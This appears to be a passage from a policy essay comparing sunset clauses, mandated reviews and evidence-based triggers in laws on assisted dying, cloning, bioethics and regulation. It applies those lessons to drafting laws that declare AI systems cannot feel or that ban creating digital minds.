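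Fraser introduced Bill C-41 on 27 October. It would remove the exclusion's end date and let people with illnesses such as Alzheimer's request assisted dying in advance, in provinces that pass laws to allow it (Aiello, *Liberals table bill restricting access to MAID for mental illness*, 2026). The bill passed second reading, the vote on its general principle, by 225 to 89 on 17 November (Horizon, *Assisted-dying legislation advances in Parliament amid controversy over safeguards*, 2026). In late November it was before the House justice committee. The exclusion would lapse unless the bill passed its remaining stages in the House and Senate before 17 March 2027.

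The deadline affected how Parliament debated the bill. The government allowed only one more day of second-reading debate, although the opposition wanted more. A Liberal MP who had chaired a committee on assisted dying agreed with Conservatives that the bill's two parts should have separate votes (The Canadian Press, *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases*, 2026). Nearly 40 Conservatives voted for the bill, although some had concerns about it. A member who supports the exclusion but opposes advance requests cannot express both views in a single vote, and voting the bill down risks letting the exclusion expire.

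Supporters of an indefinite exclusion can argue that Parliament could widen access later if doctors learn to identify incurable cases, but could not bring back someone who would have recovered. Ritchie (2026) notes in *Committee expected to recommend path forward on assisted dying for mental illness* that many of the committee's witnesses went further and asked for a permanent exclusion.

Opponents reply that waiting also does irreparable harm, because people endure years of severe suffering. Alberga interviewed a 52-year-old man who had been waiting to apply since 2021, when the government first asked experts to study the question. For people like him, each extension broke what had looked like a promise. Macfarlane (2026), in *The federal government's proposed ban on MAID for mental health*, calls the exclusion disability discrimination and an attack on personal autonomy. The Canadian Psychiatric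 Association takes no side on whether mental illness alone should qualify, but warns against reinforcing assumptions that people with mental disorders cannot make such decisions.

The courts may still decide whether the exclusion stands, because two individuals and the campaign group Dying With Dignity Canada began a constitutional challenge in 2024. One of them, Claire Elyse Brosseau, asked an Ontario court to exempt her from the exclusion while the case continued. The court refused on 3 September 2026 without ruling on whether the exclusion is constitutional, according to *Federal Government to Indefinitely Extend Mental Illness Exclusion* (Magennis and Carlson, 2026). Magennis and Carlson, who support access, had long predicted, correctly so far, that Parliament would never let the exclusion expire unless a court forced it to legislate.

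### Human cloning in the United States

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. President Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, an expert panel, to report on human cloning within ninety days. In June it recommended a federal ban on attempts to create a child by this method. It insisted on a sunset clause, so that Congress would have to reconsider the ban after three to five years, and wanted an oversight body to report on the science and the ethics before the ban expired.

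The commission supported a ban mainly on safety grounds. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, a failure rate nobody could justify in human pregnancies. The commission's members did not agree on the other moral objections, such as the effect on a child of being a genetic copy of someone else. An expiry date suited this position because the safety argument would weaken if the technique improved, and Congress would then have to face the questions the commission had not settled.

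Clinton sent Congress a bill with a five-year limit, but Congress never passed it. Almost everyone in the debate opposed cloning a baby, but they disagreed about whether scientists should be allowed to clone human embryos for research and destroy them. The House of Representatives passed bans on both uses in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate did not agree to either. An expiry date could not produce a compromise because legislators disagreed more about what to ban than about how long a ban should last.

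California acted on its own, imposing a five-year moratorium on cloning a human being that took effect in January 1998. Unless the legislature acted, the moratorium would expire at the start of 2003. The state also appointed an advisory committee, which reported in January 2002. It recommended permanently banning cloning to produce a child but allowing cloning for research under regulation. Later that year the legislature made the ban permanent and passed a separate law that expressly permitted stem-cell research using cloned embryos.

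California's legislators knew more about cloning in 2002 than when they passed the moratorium in 1997. Scientists had first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, which gave research cloning a much more definite medical purpose. Animal cloning still often failed or produced abnormal offspring. Legislators could therefore treat research and reproductive cloning differently. But a permanent ban on reproductive cloning goes further than the safety evidence alone would justify, because it will continue even if the technique becomes safe, unless someone persuades the legislature to repeal it.

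### What the dates changed

California's expiry date came closest to working as the theory predicts. It prompted a study that arrived in time, and the legislature made a decision that has lasted. Britain also reached a lasting decision, but the evidence gathered before the vote contributed little to it. Canada has mostly delayed its decision. If Bill C-41 passes, Parliament will have made a decision of sorts, but those who objected to the exclusion in 2021 still object, and a court may overturn it.

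Part of the difference lies in how easily each legislature could postpone its decision. A British resolution could only remove the suspension's expiry date, whereas Canada's Parliament replaced one date with another in a short bill. The wording of Brooke's clause helped the British government force a decision, but the government could still have postponed it with a short bill of its own, which Hogg offered to support. It chose not to because it wanted to abolish hanging and had the votes.

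None of these laws has lapsed yet. Britain kept the abolition of hanging, California kept its cloning ban, and Canada has so far kept its exclusion of mental illness from assisted dying. Silverman's original bill would have abolished hanging permanently, as Britain eventually did. The Canadian government's first draft excluded mental illness with no end date, and Canada may soon return to that position. In both countries, years of temporary law may therefore end in the law they would have had without a sunset clause.

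The British and Canadian clauses still had benefits for accountability. In Britain, a second Parliament confirmed the decision after another election, which may have made it harder for opponents to call it a passing mood. In Canada, ministers had to explain themselves each time the expiry date approached, and opponents had repeated opportunities to object. But neither case shows a legislature discovering and correcting a moral mistake.

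Three cases can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often sunset clauses succeed or how likely legislators are to correct a mistake. These cases are well known because the issues were dramatic and the legislatures voted openly. A temporary law that lapsed without a debate would attract less attention. It is also unclear whether the expiry dates changed the outcomes. British MPs might have rejected attempts to restore hanging just as firmly if the 1965 Act had been permanent from the start, and California might have held the same inquiry without a deadline.

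These cases are also an imperfect guide to a declaration that AI systems cannot feel. Letting the 1965 Act expire would have brought back the Homicide Act in Britain. Letting Canada's exclusion expire would allow deaths that many members of its Parliament consider wrong, and letting California's law expire would have removed the state's ban on cloning a child. Legislators in all three places had a strong reason to renew, whatever the evidence showed. Much less would change if a declaration about AI lapsed, so legislators would have less to fear from letting it expire, but they might also not think the question urgent enough to study before then. California's example suggests appointing people, when the law is passed, to study the question and report a year before the law expires.

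## Requiring a review and making it count

California attached both an expiry date and a study to its cloning moratorium. A review clause requires only a study, so its drafter has to find another way to make legislators respond.

### What the clause should settle

Who should review a law depends on what is uncertain about it. Baugus and Bose found that American states usually give sunset reviews to an auditor or to the legislature's own staff. They can judge whether a licensing board is worth its cost, but they have no special expertise in whether a machine can suffer or whether its suffering would matter. France splits the review of its bioethics laws. An office of deputies and senators evaluates how the law has worked in practice, while a national ethics committee consults the public and gives an opinion on the moral questions. Ohio could likewise ask scientists to report on the evidence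 about AI sentience and hold a separate public inquiry into what would follow from it.

The clause should also list the questions the review must answer. For British regulations that affect business, the Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 sets a standard list, which requires the reviewer to set out the regulation's objectives, assess how far it has achieved them, and consider whether they are still appropriate and whether a lighter rule could achieve them. For a declaration that no AI system can feel, better questions would be whether scientists have found new evidence about sentience, and whether courts or agencies have relied on the declaration to refuse anyone anything.

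Reviewers can answer the question about courts and agencies only if somebody has kept records, so the clause should specify who will keep them from the day the law takes effect. French evaluators could use figures that the country's biomedicine agency publishes regularly. Canada's parliamentary committee on assisted dying, by contrast, heard from few of the people who assess requests.

The report must also arrive early enough for legislators to use it. Article 41 of France's 2021 bioethics law, as published by the Assemblée nationale (the lower house of parliament), requires evaluators to report within four years and Parliament to examine the law again within seven. The three-year gap allows for delay, and the evaluators have already used almost a year of it.

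The simplest review clause requires nothing of the legislature once it has the report. The mildest addition requires the government to reply by a set date and give reasons for rejecting any recommendation. British ministers do this by convention when a House of Commons committee reports, normally within two months. A minister can still reject every recommendation, but opponents can quote the reasons if they later prove wrong.

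A guaranteed vote is stronger. The statute could require each house to vote on a repeal bill within ninety days if reviewers recommend repeal, so that no committee chair can block it. Congress has a similar procedure for new federal regulations. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, senators cannot filibuster a resolution to overturn a regulation if members bring the resolution within a fixed period. But a legislative house can usually change its own procedure, so a later majority could refuse to hold the vote, which makes the guarantee more useful against neglect than against determined opposition.

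With the illustrative figures used earlier, a sunset clause gained 1.75 and a bare review clause gained 1.0. If a guaranteed vote raised the chance that a review corrects a mistake from 0.3 to 0.4 and changed nothing else, the review clause would gain 2.0. It would then do better than the sunset clause, even though legislators would still correct fewer mistakes under it, because it cannot cause a sound law to lapse.

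A government that dislikes a review can withhold its funding without repealing the clause that requires it. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Jean-François Delfraissy* (2026), the president of France's ethics committee told deputies that the American president's ethics committee had stopped work in Donald Trump's first term and disappeared in his second. A legislature can set aside money for the review when it passes the law, but later legislatures can take it back. It may be safer to assign the review to a body with other duties and its own budget, such as a state auditor.

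Vacancies can also stall a review. In 2021 France cut the terms of its ethics committee's members from four years to three, so half the seats now come up for renewal every eighteen months. An evaluation of the 2021 law found that each round of appointments takes months and holds up the committee's work, and recommended going back to four years.

### France's bioethics laws since 1994

France created its national ethics committee, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE), in 1983. In 1994, after years of reports and sharp disagreement about assisted reproduction, Parliament passed three bioethics laws. Only the law on organ donation, assisted reproduction and prenatal diagnosis required a review. *Les lois françaises de bioéthique* (Thouvenin, 2019) traces what happened next.

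Parliament was to re-examine that law within five years, by 1999, after an evaluation by OPECST, its office for studying science and technology. The discovery of human embryonic stem cells then raised the question of whether researchers could use embryos that couples no longer wanted. The government feared another stormy debate and did not submit a bill until June 2001. Parliament passed it in August 2004.

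| Law due for review | Deadline | Revision passed | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 law on organ donation and reproduction | 1999 | August 2004 | Created the biomedicine agency; kept the ban on embryo research but allowed exemptions for five years |
| 2004 law | August 2009 | July 2011 | Made the system of exemptions permanent; allowed kidney exchanges between pairs of donors and patients |
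| 2011 law | July 2018 | August 2021 | Opened assisted reproduction to single women and female couples |
| 2021 law | August 2028 | Not yet | |

All three revisions came after the deadline. The pandemic explains part of the three-year delay to the 2021 law, but the government was already a year late when it submitted its bill in July 2019, before the pandemic began. Missing a deadline had no consequence because the old law stayed in force.

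The revision of the 2004 law had the shortest delay, about two years, and that law was the only one of the three with an important part set to expire. Its exemptions for embryo research were due to end in February 2011. Thouvenin writes that this temporary scheme influenced the whole review, although the new law still came five months after the expiry date. One case proves little, but it suggests that a drafter can speed up a review by putting an expiry date on a single provision that both sides care about.

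Since 2011 the government has had to allow a public consultation, the États généraux de la bioéthique, before it proposes any reform in this field. If no reform is planned, the CCNE must hold one at least every five years. OPECST must then assess the CCNE's report on the consultation, but its assessment can come too late to be useful. The CCNE delivered its report on the 2018 consultation in July of that year. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Examen du rapport sur l’évaluation* (2019), OPECST met on 4 July 2019 to examine its own assessment, the same month the government submitted its bill.

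The latest consultation began in January 2026. The CCNE's *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* reports 330 events with about 20,000 participants, and 118 hearings. A committee of thirty citizens also considered genetic testing for the general population and restraint in medical care. Its members were drawn by lot from volunteers aged 21 to 78, according to *États généraux de la bioéthique* by CESE, the state advisory council that helped to run the committee. People who volunteer for such a committee or go to a public debate on bioethics are unlikely to be typical, so the process is better at finding arguments than at measuring opinion.

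OPECST's evaluation of the 2021 law was due in August 2025 but was not ready until June 2026. The Assemblée nationale's *Examen du rapport d'information sur l'évaluation de la loi bioéthique de 2021* (2026) records that the evaluation has 400 pages and 80 recommendations, and that it followed about forty hearings and visits to Spain and the United Kingdom. The CCNE published its own opinion in early December and hopes it will serve as a "compass" for the next bioethics law. Deputies expect the revision in 2028. France elects a new president in 2027, so a government that took no part in the consultation will decide how much of it to use.

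### Changing a law and improving it

A review may not lead the legislature to change the law, and even if it does, the change may not improve anything. For example, France's 2011 revision allowed kidney exchange, which had little effect. In an exchange, two families swap donors because each donor is incompatible with their own relative. The Agence de la biomédecine's *Bioethics laws* lists this among that year's "significant changes", but Thouvenin considers the 2011 changes marginal.

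The number of operations supports Thouvenin on this point. French hospitals have carried out fewer than ten of these transplants a year since 2011, against about a hundred a year in Britain. The 2021 revision allowed chains of up to six pairs, and hospitals have since completed one with three pairs and one with four. OPECST's evaluators found that one obstacle is a French rule requiring surgeons to finish every operation in a chain within 24 hours, and recommended dropping it. Parliament had changed the law twice, with little benefit to patients, before a review identified this obstacle. If legislators leave the recommendation for the next general revision, patients will wait until at least 2028.

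They need not wait, because Parliament can legislate between reviews. In 2011, after a long consultation, it kept the ban on embryo research and made the exemptions permanent. In August 2013, after elections had produced a new majority, it passed a separate law that authorised the research under strict conditions. The review clause did not require or prevent this change. Anyone who thinks an embryo has the moral status of a child will call the 2013 law a step backwards, and an evaluation of how the law works could not show that they are wrong.

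The 2021 revision is the best argument for the French system. Parliament opened assisted reproduction to single women and female couples after some 500 hours of debate and seven votes, the last of them 326 to 115, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le Parlement adopte définitivement la loi de bioéthique*. Five years later, deputies could compare the predictions with the results. At the hearing with Delfraissy, Marie-Charlotte Garin, an ecologist deputy, said several fears raised in the debates had not come true. Delfraissy said demand had exceeded every forecast, and another deputy reported average waits of up to 24 months for donated eggs. Legislators can act on such findings, for example by funding more clinics.

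Thibault Bazin, a conservative, asked Delfraissy why risks that the ethics committee had once identified seemed to shrink as public demand grew, even though the ethical issues were the same. France has relaxed several of its main restrictions since 1994. This could mean that Parliament was correcting mistakes, or that the public was getting used to new practices. Later reviewers cannot tell which just by noting that fewer people object.

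Delfraissy told the deputies that he had changed his mind about whether a bioethics law every seven years is suitable. He now thinks the hardest questions involve several subjects, and he values a process that gives Parliament the views of citizens and experts together. He runs much of that process, so he is not neutral, but his argument is reasonable. Genetic testing, for instance, affects reproduction, privacy and the health budget, and separate bills might deal with each badly. The disadvantage of a single bill is that a dispute about embryos can delay a simple correction.

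### Reviews with a threat behind them

American sunset laws combine a review with a threat of abolition, so one would expect their reviews to change more than a review clause alone could. Many states rushed to adopt these laws in the late 1970s, but interest then faded, and some turned to softer performance audits. Baugus and Bose found that five states had repealed their sunset laws and three had never had one.

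In the eleven states examined, mostly for years between 2005 and 2014, legislatures completed 505 reviews and ended 104 of the boards or laws concerned, or 21 percent. Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees, accounts for most of these endings, with 79 out of 274 reviews. The other ten states ended 25 of 231, about 11 percent. Alaska renewed all 17 of its boards and Connecticut all 12.

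A review can succeed without abolishing a board, since the board may deserve to survive. In a further sample of fifteen reports, which Baugus and Bose describe as unscientific, seven boards or statutes survived with significant changes or recommendations, and five survived without them. In a typical result, Maryland decided to close its separate board for electrologists, who remove hair permanently, and put their licensing under the nursing board because there were too few electrologists to pay for their own.

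A Nevada study estimated that sunset reviews saved Texas $783.7 million over 27 years and cost $28.6 million, a return of about $27 for every dollar spent. Yet Jonathan Waller, in a 2009 dissertation, found that states with sunset laws spent only slightly less per person than other states, a difference that could be due to chance. These findings can both be true, because Texas saved about $29 million a year on average, far too little to show up in a budget of tens of billions. Baugus and Bose suggest another explanation, that the less efficient states adopted sunset laws and then caught up with the rest.

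### The estimate of 27 percent

*An Iridescent Sunset* (2025), by Ryan Quandt and Tanner Jones in the Journal of Regulatory Economics, reports a far larger benefit. It uses about sixty years of state data to compare the economies of states that adopted sunset laws with those of other states, and examines groups of adopters separately. On average, it associates adoption with real GDP per person about 27 percent, or roughly $9,000, higher within ten years. The gains taper off after about five years. Quandt, an economist at the Cicero Institute, a think tank, summarises the study for the Archbridge Institute.

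A state would have to grow about 2.4 percentage points faster every year than it otherwise would to end up 27 percent ahead after ten years. American GDP per person has grown by about 2 percent a year over the long run, so adopting a sunset law would have to more than double a state's normal growth rate. The Texas savings come to less than $2 a year for each resident. Budget savings don't include any output gained when reviews remove rules that keep people out of work or businesses out of a market. But it is hard to see how closing or reorganising a modest number of boards could produce thousands of dollars per person.

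Part of the effect is more likely explained by when states adopted the laws. Most adopters passed them within a few years of 1976, when oil prices were rising and state economies were diverging for reasons unrelated to licensing boards. Alaska's pipeline, for example, began to carry oil in 1977. In a statistical comparison, growth that came from oil or from other reforms of the period can look like an effect of sunset laws. Researchers also have few states to compare the adopters with in later years, because almost every state has had a sunset law at some point.

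Quandt's own checks also suggest this. When he and Jones excluded states without a good match, the average effect became "meaningfully smaller", and he concludes that a subset of states accounts for the largest estimates. Some groups of adopters had small or even negative effects. The part of the gain that disappeared under the fairer comparison was probably due to differences between the states rather than to the law.

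Quandt argues that agency reviews help mainly in the first cycles, when they clear a backlog of useless bodies, and that agencies later learn how to survive them. This is plausible even if the 27 percent figure is not. He also reports a gain of about $3,000 per person in Tennessee, one of four states where individual regulations expire as well as agencies, but a single state is weak evidence. These findings are hard to apply to moral questions. The gain from closing a redundant board can be measured, but a state gains from dropping a declaration about AI sentience only if the declaration was wrong.

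### Reviews of federal regulations

Frazier thinks legislators who cannot agree on a sunset clause should at least require regular reviews of AI laws. He cites the experience of federal agencies, using figures from 2007 and 2014 reports by the Government Accountability Office, which audits those agencies for Congress. Between 2001 and 2006, nine agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations, and according to Frazier very little changed. The 2014 report examined hundreds of reviews at 22 agencies and found that the agencies had revised, clarified or eliminated some of the text in 90 percent of them.

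Frazier suggests that agencies had begun to take reviews more seriously. The agencies had probably also changed which rules they reviewed. In 2011 President Obama told them to look for rules that might be outdated, ineffective or too burdensome. An agency that chooses a rule because it looks faulty will usually find something to change, while one that works through a compulsory list will often find nothing wrong. This difference in selection weakens Frazier's argument that if 90 percent of reviewed rules needed reform, many statutes probably do too. The 90 percent also includes rules that an agency merely clarified.

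Some of the changes were valuable. Frazier quotes examples collected by Joseph Aldy of the Harvard Kennedy School. The Department of Labor aligned its labels for hazardous chemicals with the international standard, which it expected to save manufacturers about $2.5 billion over five years. Simpler reporting rules for hospitals were expected to save $5 billion over the same period. These are among the clearest cases of a review improving the law, although the figures are forecasts of savings to regulated organisations and do not include any protection the public might lose.

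Aldy recommends that agencies explain, when they issue a major rule, how they will later judge whether it has worked. Legislators who declare that AI systems cannot feel could similarly record what evidence would persuade them that they were wrong. Some may answer that no evidence would, and a sponsor who needs their votes should find that out before paying for a scientific review.

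## Setting triggers and delegating the power to amend

Legislators who record what evidence would change their minds can also give that evidence legal effect by writing it into the law as a trigger. The trigger can take effect in the law's second year if the evidence arrives then, and nobody has to reopen the question if nothing happens for ten years. But unlike a fixed date, a trigger requires someone to certify that the event has occurred.

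Certification can cause disputes even when the event seems unmistakable. When the US Supreme Court overruled Roe v. Wade in June 2022, thirteen states had already passed abortion bans that would take effect if it did. Missouri's attorney general certified the event the same day. North Dakota's certified it within days, but a judge found that he had acted too early because the Court had published its opinion but not yet issued its formal judgment. An official who had to certify whether an AI system can feel would have far more room for error.

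### Five choices in drafting a trigger

The drafter of a trigger has to choose an indicator, set a threshold, say who certifies that it has been met, and specify what happens then. The law also needs a way to replace the indicator if it turns out to be the wrong one. A trigger that Congress created in 2003 for Medicare, the US health programme for older people, shows how much these choices matter.

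Medicare gets its money from payroll taxes, premiums and general taxation. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2022) explains that the programme's trustees must project each year whether general taxation will have to cover more than 45 percent of spending in the current year or any of the next six. If they project this two years running, they issue a funding warning. The president must then propose legislation within 15 days of submitting the next budget, and Congress must consider it on a fast track.

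The threshold and the certifier work well. The trustees look several years ahead, which gives lawmakers time to act, and the two-year rule stops a single unusual forecast from starting the process. The trustees also have little discretion because the statute defines every term in the calculation.

The indicator is more doubtful, because it favours some remedies over others. Suppose Medicare spends 100 and receives 52 from its own taxes and premiums, so that general taxation covers 48 percent. Raising payroll taxes by 5 would reduce that share to 43 percent. Cutting spending by 5 would save the Treasury just as much, but the share would be 43 out of 95, or about 45.3 percent, still slightly over the threshold.

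The consequence has failed almost completely, with sixteen warnings leading to one proposal. The trustees issued a warning every year from 2007 to 2013 and have done so every year since 2018. President George W. Bush sent Congress a proposal in 2008, and Congress did not act on it. Bush and Obama both treated the duty as advisory, because the Constitution lets the president judge which measures to recommend. In June 2026, AARP's *Medicare Trust Fund Still Faces Shortfall in 7 Years, 2026 Report Says* (2026) reported a ninth straight year of warnings and noted that no president had sent a proposal in more than a decade.

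Part of the reason is that any remedy would mean higher taxes or lower benefits. Dropping a declaration that AI systems cannot feel would cost voters nothing, so legislators might respond more readily, but they would also be under less pressure to do so.

Planners have studied the choice of indicators more closely than legislators have. In 2001 Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave proposed that policies made under great uncertainty include signposts (information to track) and triggers (the values at which the government acts). Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, apply a related approach to the Delta Programme, which protects the Netherlands against flooding. They work backwards from when existing defences would fail. If a new barrier takes fifteen years to plan and build, the signal has to come at least fifteen years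 before then.

Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish signposts that track causes, such as sea level, from those that track results, such as flood damage. Causes tend to give earlier and clearer signals, while results are more likely to convince the officials who must act. For a law declaring that AI systems cannot feel, a cause to track would be a change in how developers build their systems, and a result would be a court case whose outcome depended on the declaration. The court case would be much easier to certify, but it might come long after the harm began.

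They also ask whether a signpost is measurable, reliable and timely, whether it will convince decision-makers, and whether it is connected to an institution that can respond. The Medicare indicator is measurable and timely but fails on the last two. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, a 2019 paper, adds that the set of signposts should be complete but no larger than necessary.

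A signal can lead to research instead of an immediate change of policy. When scientists reported that the sea might rise faster than the Delta Programme had assumed, the programme first investigated the possible consequences rather than speeding up its works.

### Planned adaptation and its record

A trigger is more useful if somebody is gathering the evidence that could set it off. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, use the term planned adaptation for schemes that commit both to re-evaluating an existing policy from scratch and to gathering new facts for that purpose. They examined 32 American initiatives for revising rules and found that only five qualified. Some agencies had changed rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency had produced a series of studies of its rules, but its staff could not recall anyone using the studies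 to revise a rule.

The most developed of the five programmes is the system for setting air quality standards. Amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1977 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for common air pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarise the evidence, and a committee of outside experts checks their summary. Policy officials consider whether to change the standard only after that check. McCray and colleagues found that all five programmes separate assessing the evidence from deciding whether to change the rules.

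The EPA has often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. But it has completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. Its early rules on soot covered all suspended particles. When research linked the harm to smaller particles, the agency switched to measuring those under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5. Congress had funded a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. If the law had permanently fixed which particles to measure, regulators might still be measuring the wrong ones.

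These reviews start on a schedule, but another of the five programmes, the National Transportation Safety Board, responds to events by investigating every civil aviation accident. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 aircraft failed in flight and critics accused officials of resisting the board's recommendations. It has issued more than 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have adopted over 80 percent of them. A sentience regulator would find the events it needs to investigate harder to detect than plane crashes, because an AI system might suffer without anyone noticing.

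Separating the science from the decision has not kept air quality standards out of politics. The EPA tightened its soot standard in 2024 and then, under President Trump, asked a court to strike it down. The court refused in June 2026 (Daly (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). As of July, the agency had until early 2027 to designate the areas that exceed the standard (Silva (2026), in *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules*). In August industry groups asked the Supreme Court to intervene, arguing that the earlier scientific review had not been "thorough" (Chemnick (2026), in *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*). So far the standard has survived a hostile administration because courts can enforce the statute behind it, whereas the Medicare trigger has had no comparable enforcement.

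McCray and colleagues also argue that a permanent decision discourages research, since few funders will pay to investigate a question that the government has closed. A declaration that AI systems cannot feel could have this effect. A law that commits the government to considering new evidence gives people a reason to produce it, which makes a mistake more likely to be found.

### A ban that ends when conditions are met

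A trigger can also end a ban. The blog post *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* argues that governments should try to prevent anyone from creating digital minds (AI systems with minds that matter morally), but only until certain exit conditions are met.

The case for making a ban on creating digital minds provisional is that the reasons for it may not last. People now show little concern for such minds and would probably mistreat them on a large scale. Even those who wanted to treat them well would not know how, and measures that keep powerful AI systems safe might harm digital minds. Public concern, scientific knowledge and safety methods could all improve. People who think nobody should ever create a digital mind might accept a provisional ban as a compromise, because the present alternative is no ban.

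The post sorts possible exit conditions into four classes. It does not rank them by how easy they are to certify, though some are much easier than others.

| Class | Example of an exit condition | Difficulty of certifying it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The risk of large-scale digital suffering is suitably low | Very hard, because people would first need to agree on how to estimate the risk |
| Technology | Researchers can reliably monitor the states that affect a digital mind's welfare | Hard, because checking the monitor would require some other way to know what the system feels |
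| Knowledge | Evidence largely settles which systems are digital minds and what their interests are | Hard, though a survey could measure whether experts agree |
| Society | Institutions exist that would protect digital minds' basic interests | Easier, because anyone can check whether a legislature has created and funded them |

Two of the post's tests are especially useful to a drafter. The first is reversibility, because exit conditions should be stricter if ending the ban would be hard to undo. A government that regretted ending the ban could stop the creation of more digital minds and protect existing ones, but it could not return to a world without them. The second is how easy a condition is to specify, because one that sounds right is useless if nobody can state it concretely enough to apply.

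These tests can conflict. The conditions about risk and knowledge bear most directly on whether digital minds would fare well, but they are the hardest to specify. The existence of a protective agency is easy to verify but is much weaker evidence of how digital minds would fare. A statute could require both a working agency and broad agreement among experts. The conditions also depend on what would replace the ban, because a state planning only to protect digital minds from mistreatment would need different conditions from one planning to integrate them into society.

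Unlike a law with a sunset clause, a ban with an exit condition continues unless someone certifies that the condition holds, so a cautious or inactive certifier could extend it indefinitely. The post therefore recommends a way to adjust the conditions as evidence and circumstances change.

A more basic difficulty is that regulators need an indicator from the ban's first day to tell which systems are digital minds and therefore prohibited. They could instead ban features that scientists associate with consciousness, but this might stop much of AI development. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, argue that these features closely overlap with those needed for general intelligence, though they call this part of their work speculative and contested.

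### What a positive test would show

Suppose scientists develop a test for sentience in AI systems and a legislature wants to use it as a trigger. Of 1,000 different systems in some class, 10 percent are sentient. The test detects 80 percent of the sentient systems and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest.

The test would flag 80 of the 100 sentient systems and 90 of the 900 others. Of the 170 flagged systems, 80, or about 47 percent, would be sentient. This is much higher than the original 10 percent, but most flags would still be wrong. This percentage depends heavily on how common sentience is in the class.

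| Share of systems that are sentient | Probability that a flagged system is sentient |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 25% | 73% |
| 50% | 89% |

If each flag automatically changed a system's legal status, there would be 90 mistaken changes for every 80 correct ones. This would be worthwhile only if a correct change did at least 1.125 times as much good as a mistaken one did harm. Granting property or voting rights by mistake could do great harm and be hard to reverse, so a flag should not trigger those rights automatically. A mistaken ban on gratuitous cruelty would do very little harm, so a legislature might reasonably let a flag trigger a temporary ban while it investigated.

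For anything more, a review is the better consequence because it can bring in further evidence. For example, a second test with the same error rates would flag 64 of the 80 sentient systems and 9 of the 90 others. A system that both tests flagged would have about an 88 percent probability of being sentient. This assumes that the tests make independent errors. If both relied on a system's reports about itself, they might wrongly flag the same systems, and the second flag would add little evidence. The review would also have to consider the 830 systems that the first test did not flag, since 20 of them would be sentient.

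No test for sentience has known error rates. Measuring them would require trying the test on systems whose sentience was already established, much as doctors compare a scan with a biopsy. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can conclusively observe whether another system or organism is conscious. The model's developers instead checked whether it gave plausible answers for familiar cases, where the evidence should, for instance, raise confidence that humans are conscious and lower it for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Such checks can expose a bad model, but they cannot show how often it goes wrong on harder cases.

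Chandaria and colleagues propose a different model that combines evidence about a system with the user's confidence in competing theories of what consciousness depends on. For current language models, it gives probabilities from below 1 percent to roughly 80 percent, depending on the assumptions. They warn that this range shows how much the assumptions matter and is not an empirical estimate. If a statute set its threshold at 50 percent, whoever chose the assumptions could decide whether the trigger was met.

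Automatic triggers make more sense where people can measure the indicator. In the Financial Times piece *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty*, a Penn State law professor proposes that legislators pass AI laws now that would take effect only when benchmarks were met. For instance, unemployment benefits might rise if job losses mounted. Courts would settle disputes about whether a trigger had been met. They can do that when the trigger is based on employment statistics or the amount of computing power used to train a model, but if the trigger were sentience, they would have to answer the question that the legislature had left open.

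### A scientific finding as a trigger

Rost's proposal for the AI personhood bans avoids this problem. In The Regulatory Review, he suggests that a ban should enter a mandatory period of legislative review if a body such as the National Academies found that scientific understanding of "AI cognitive states has materially changed". The National Academies are private institutions that advise the US government on science. Their finding would not itself give an AI system any status.

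The National Academies would be a good certifier. McCray and colleagues note that sponsors of their studies cannot choose the panel members or approve the draft reports. But someone must commission and pay for each study. The Academies once reviewed nutrition standards for people about every five years, but the reviews became occasional after the programme lost its core funding in 1995. Rost's trigger might never operate simply because nobody had ordered an assessment. The statute should therefore require assessments at fixed intervals and set aside money for them. Several states could share the cost.

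The phrase "materially changed" is also too broad and too vague. It would cover stronger evidence that AI systems cannot feel, and someone would have to decide whether a cautiously worded report met the standard. It would be clearer to ask the panel directly whether, for example, there is now a realistic possibility that some AI system in use can feel. The panel could answer yes without claiming to know that any system does.

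Rost does not specify what legislators would have to do during the review period. The Medicare trigger had a much more precise threshold and required more of politicians, yet they ignored it almost every time. A trigger for review should at least require a public hearing and a vote by a set date.

### Britain's power to recognise more animals

Rost offers British law on animal sentience as a model. He writes that the United Kingdom set up a permanent body to keep Parliament informed of new research, "rather than legislating which species qualify". But section 5 of the *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* does specify which animals qualify: all vertebrates except humans, all cephalopod molluscs, such as octopuses and squid, and all decapod crustaceans, such as crabs and shrimps.

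The committee has no say in what is on that list. The Secretary of State appoints its members, and the Act allows them to report on whether the government has paid "all due regard" to a policy's possible harm to the welfare of sentient animals. A minister must reply to Parliament within three months, not counting recesses, but can reject the committee's advice. The UK government's *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report* (2026), for instance, addresses the committee's findings on restricting lead ammunition.

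Parliament chose the animals itself, with the help of a scientific review. According to Defra's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022), the environment department commissioned the review from the London School of Economics in 2020, before the bill existed. As introduced, the bill covered only vertebrates. The peer-reviewed report was published on 19 November 2021, and the government proposed an amendment adding the two groups the same day, according to UK Parliament's *Amendments to be moved on report* (2021).

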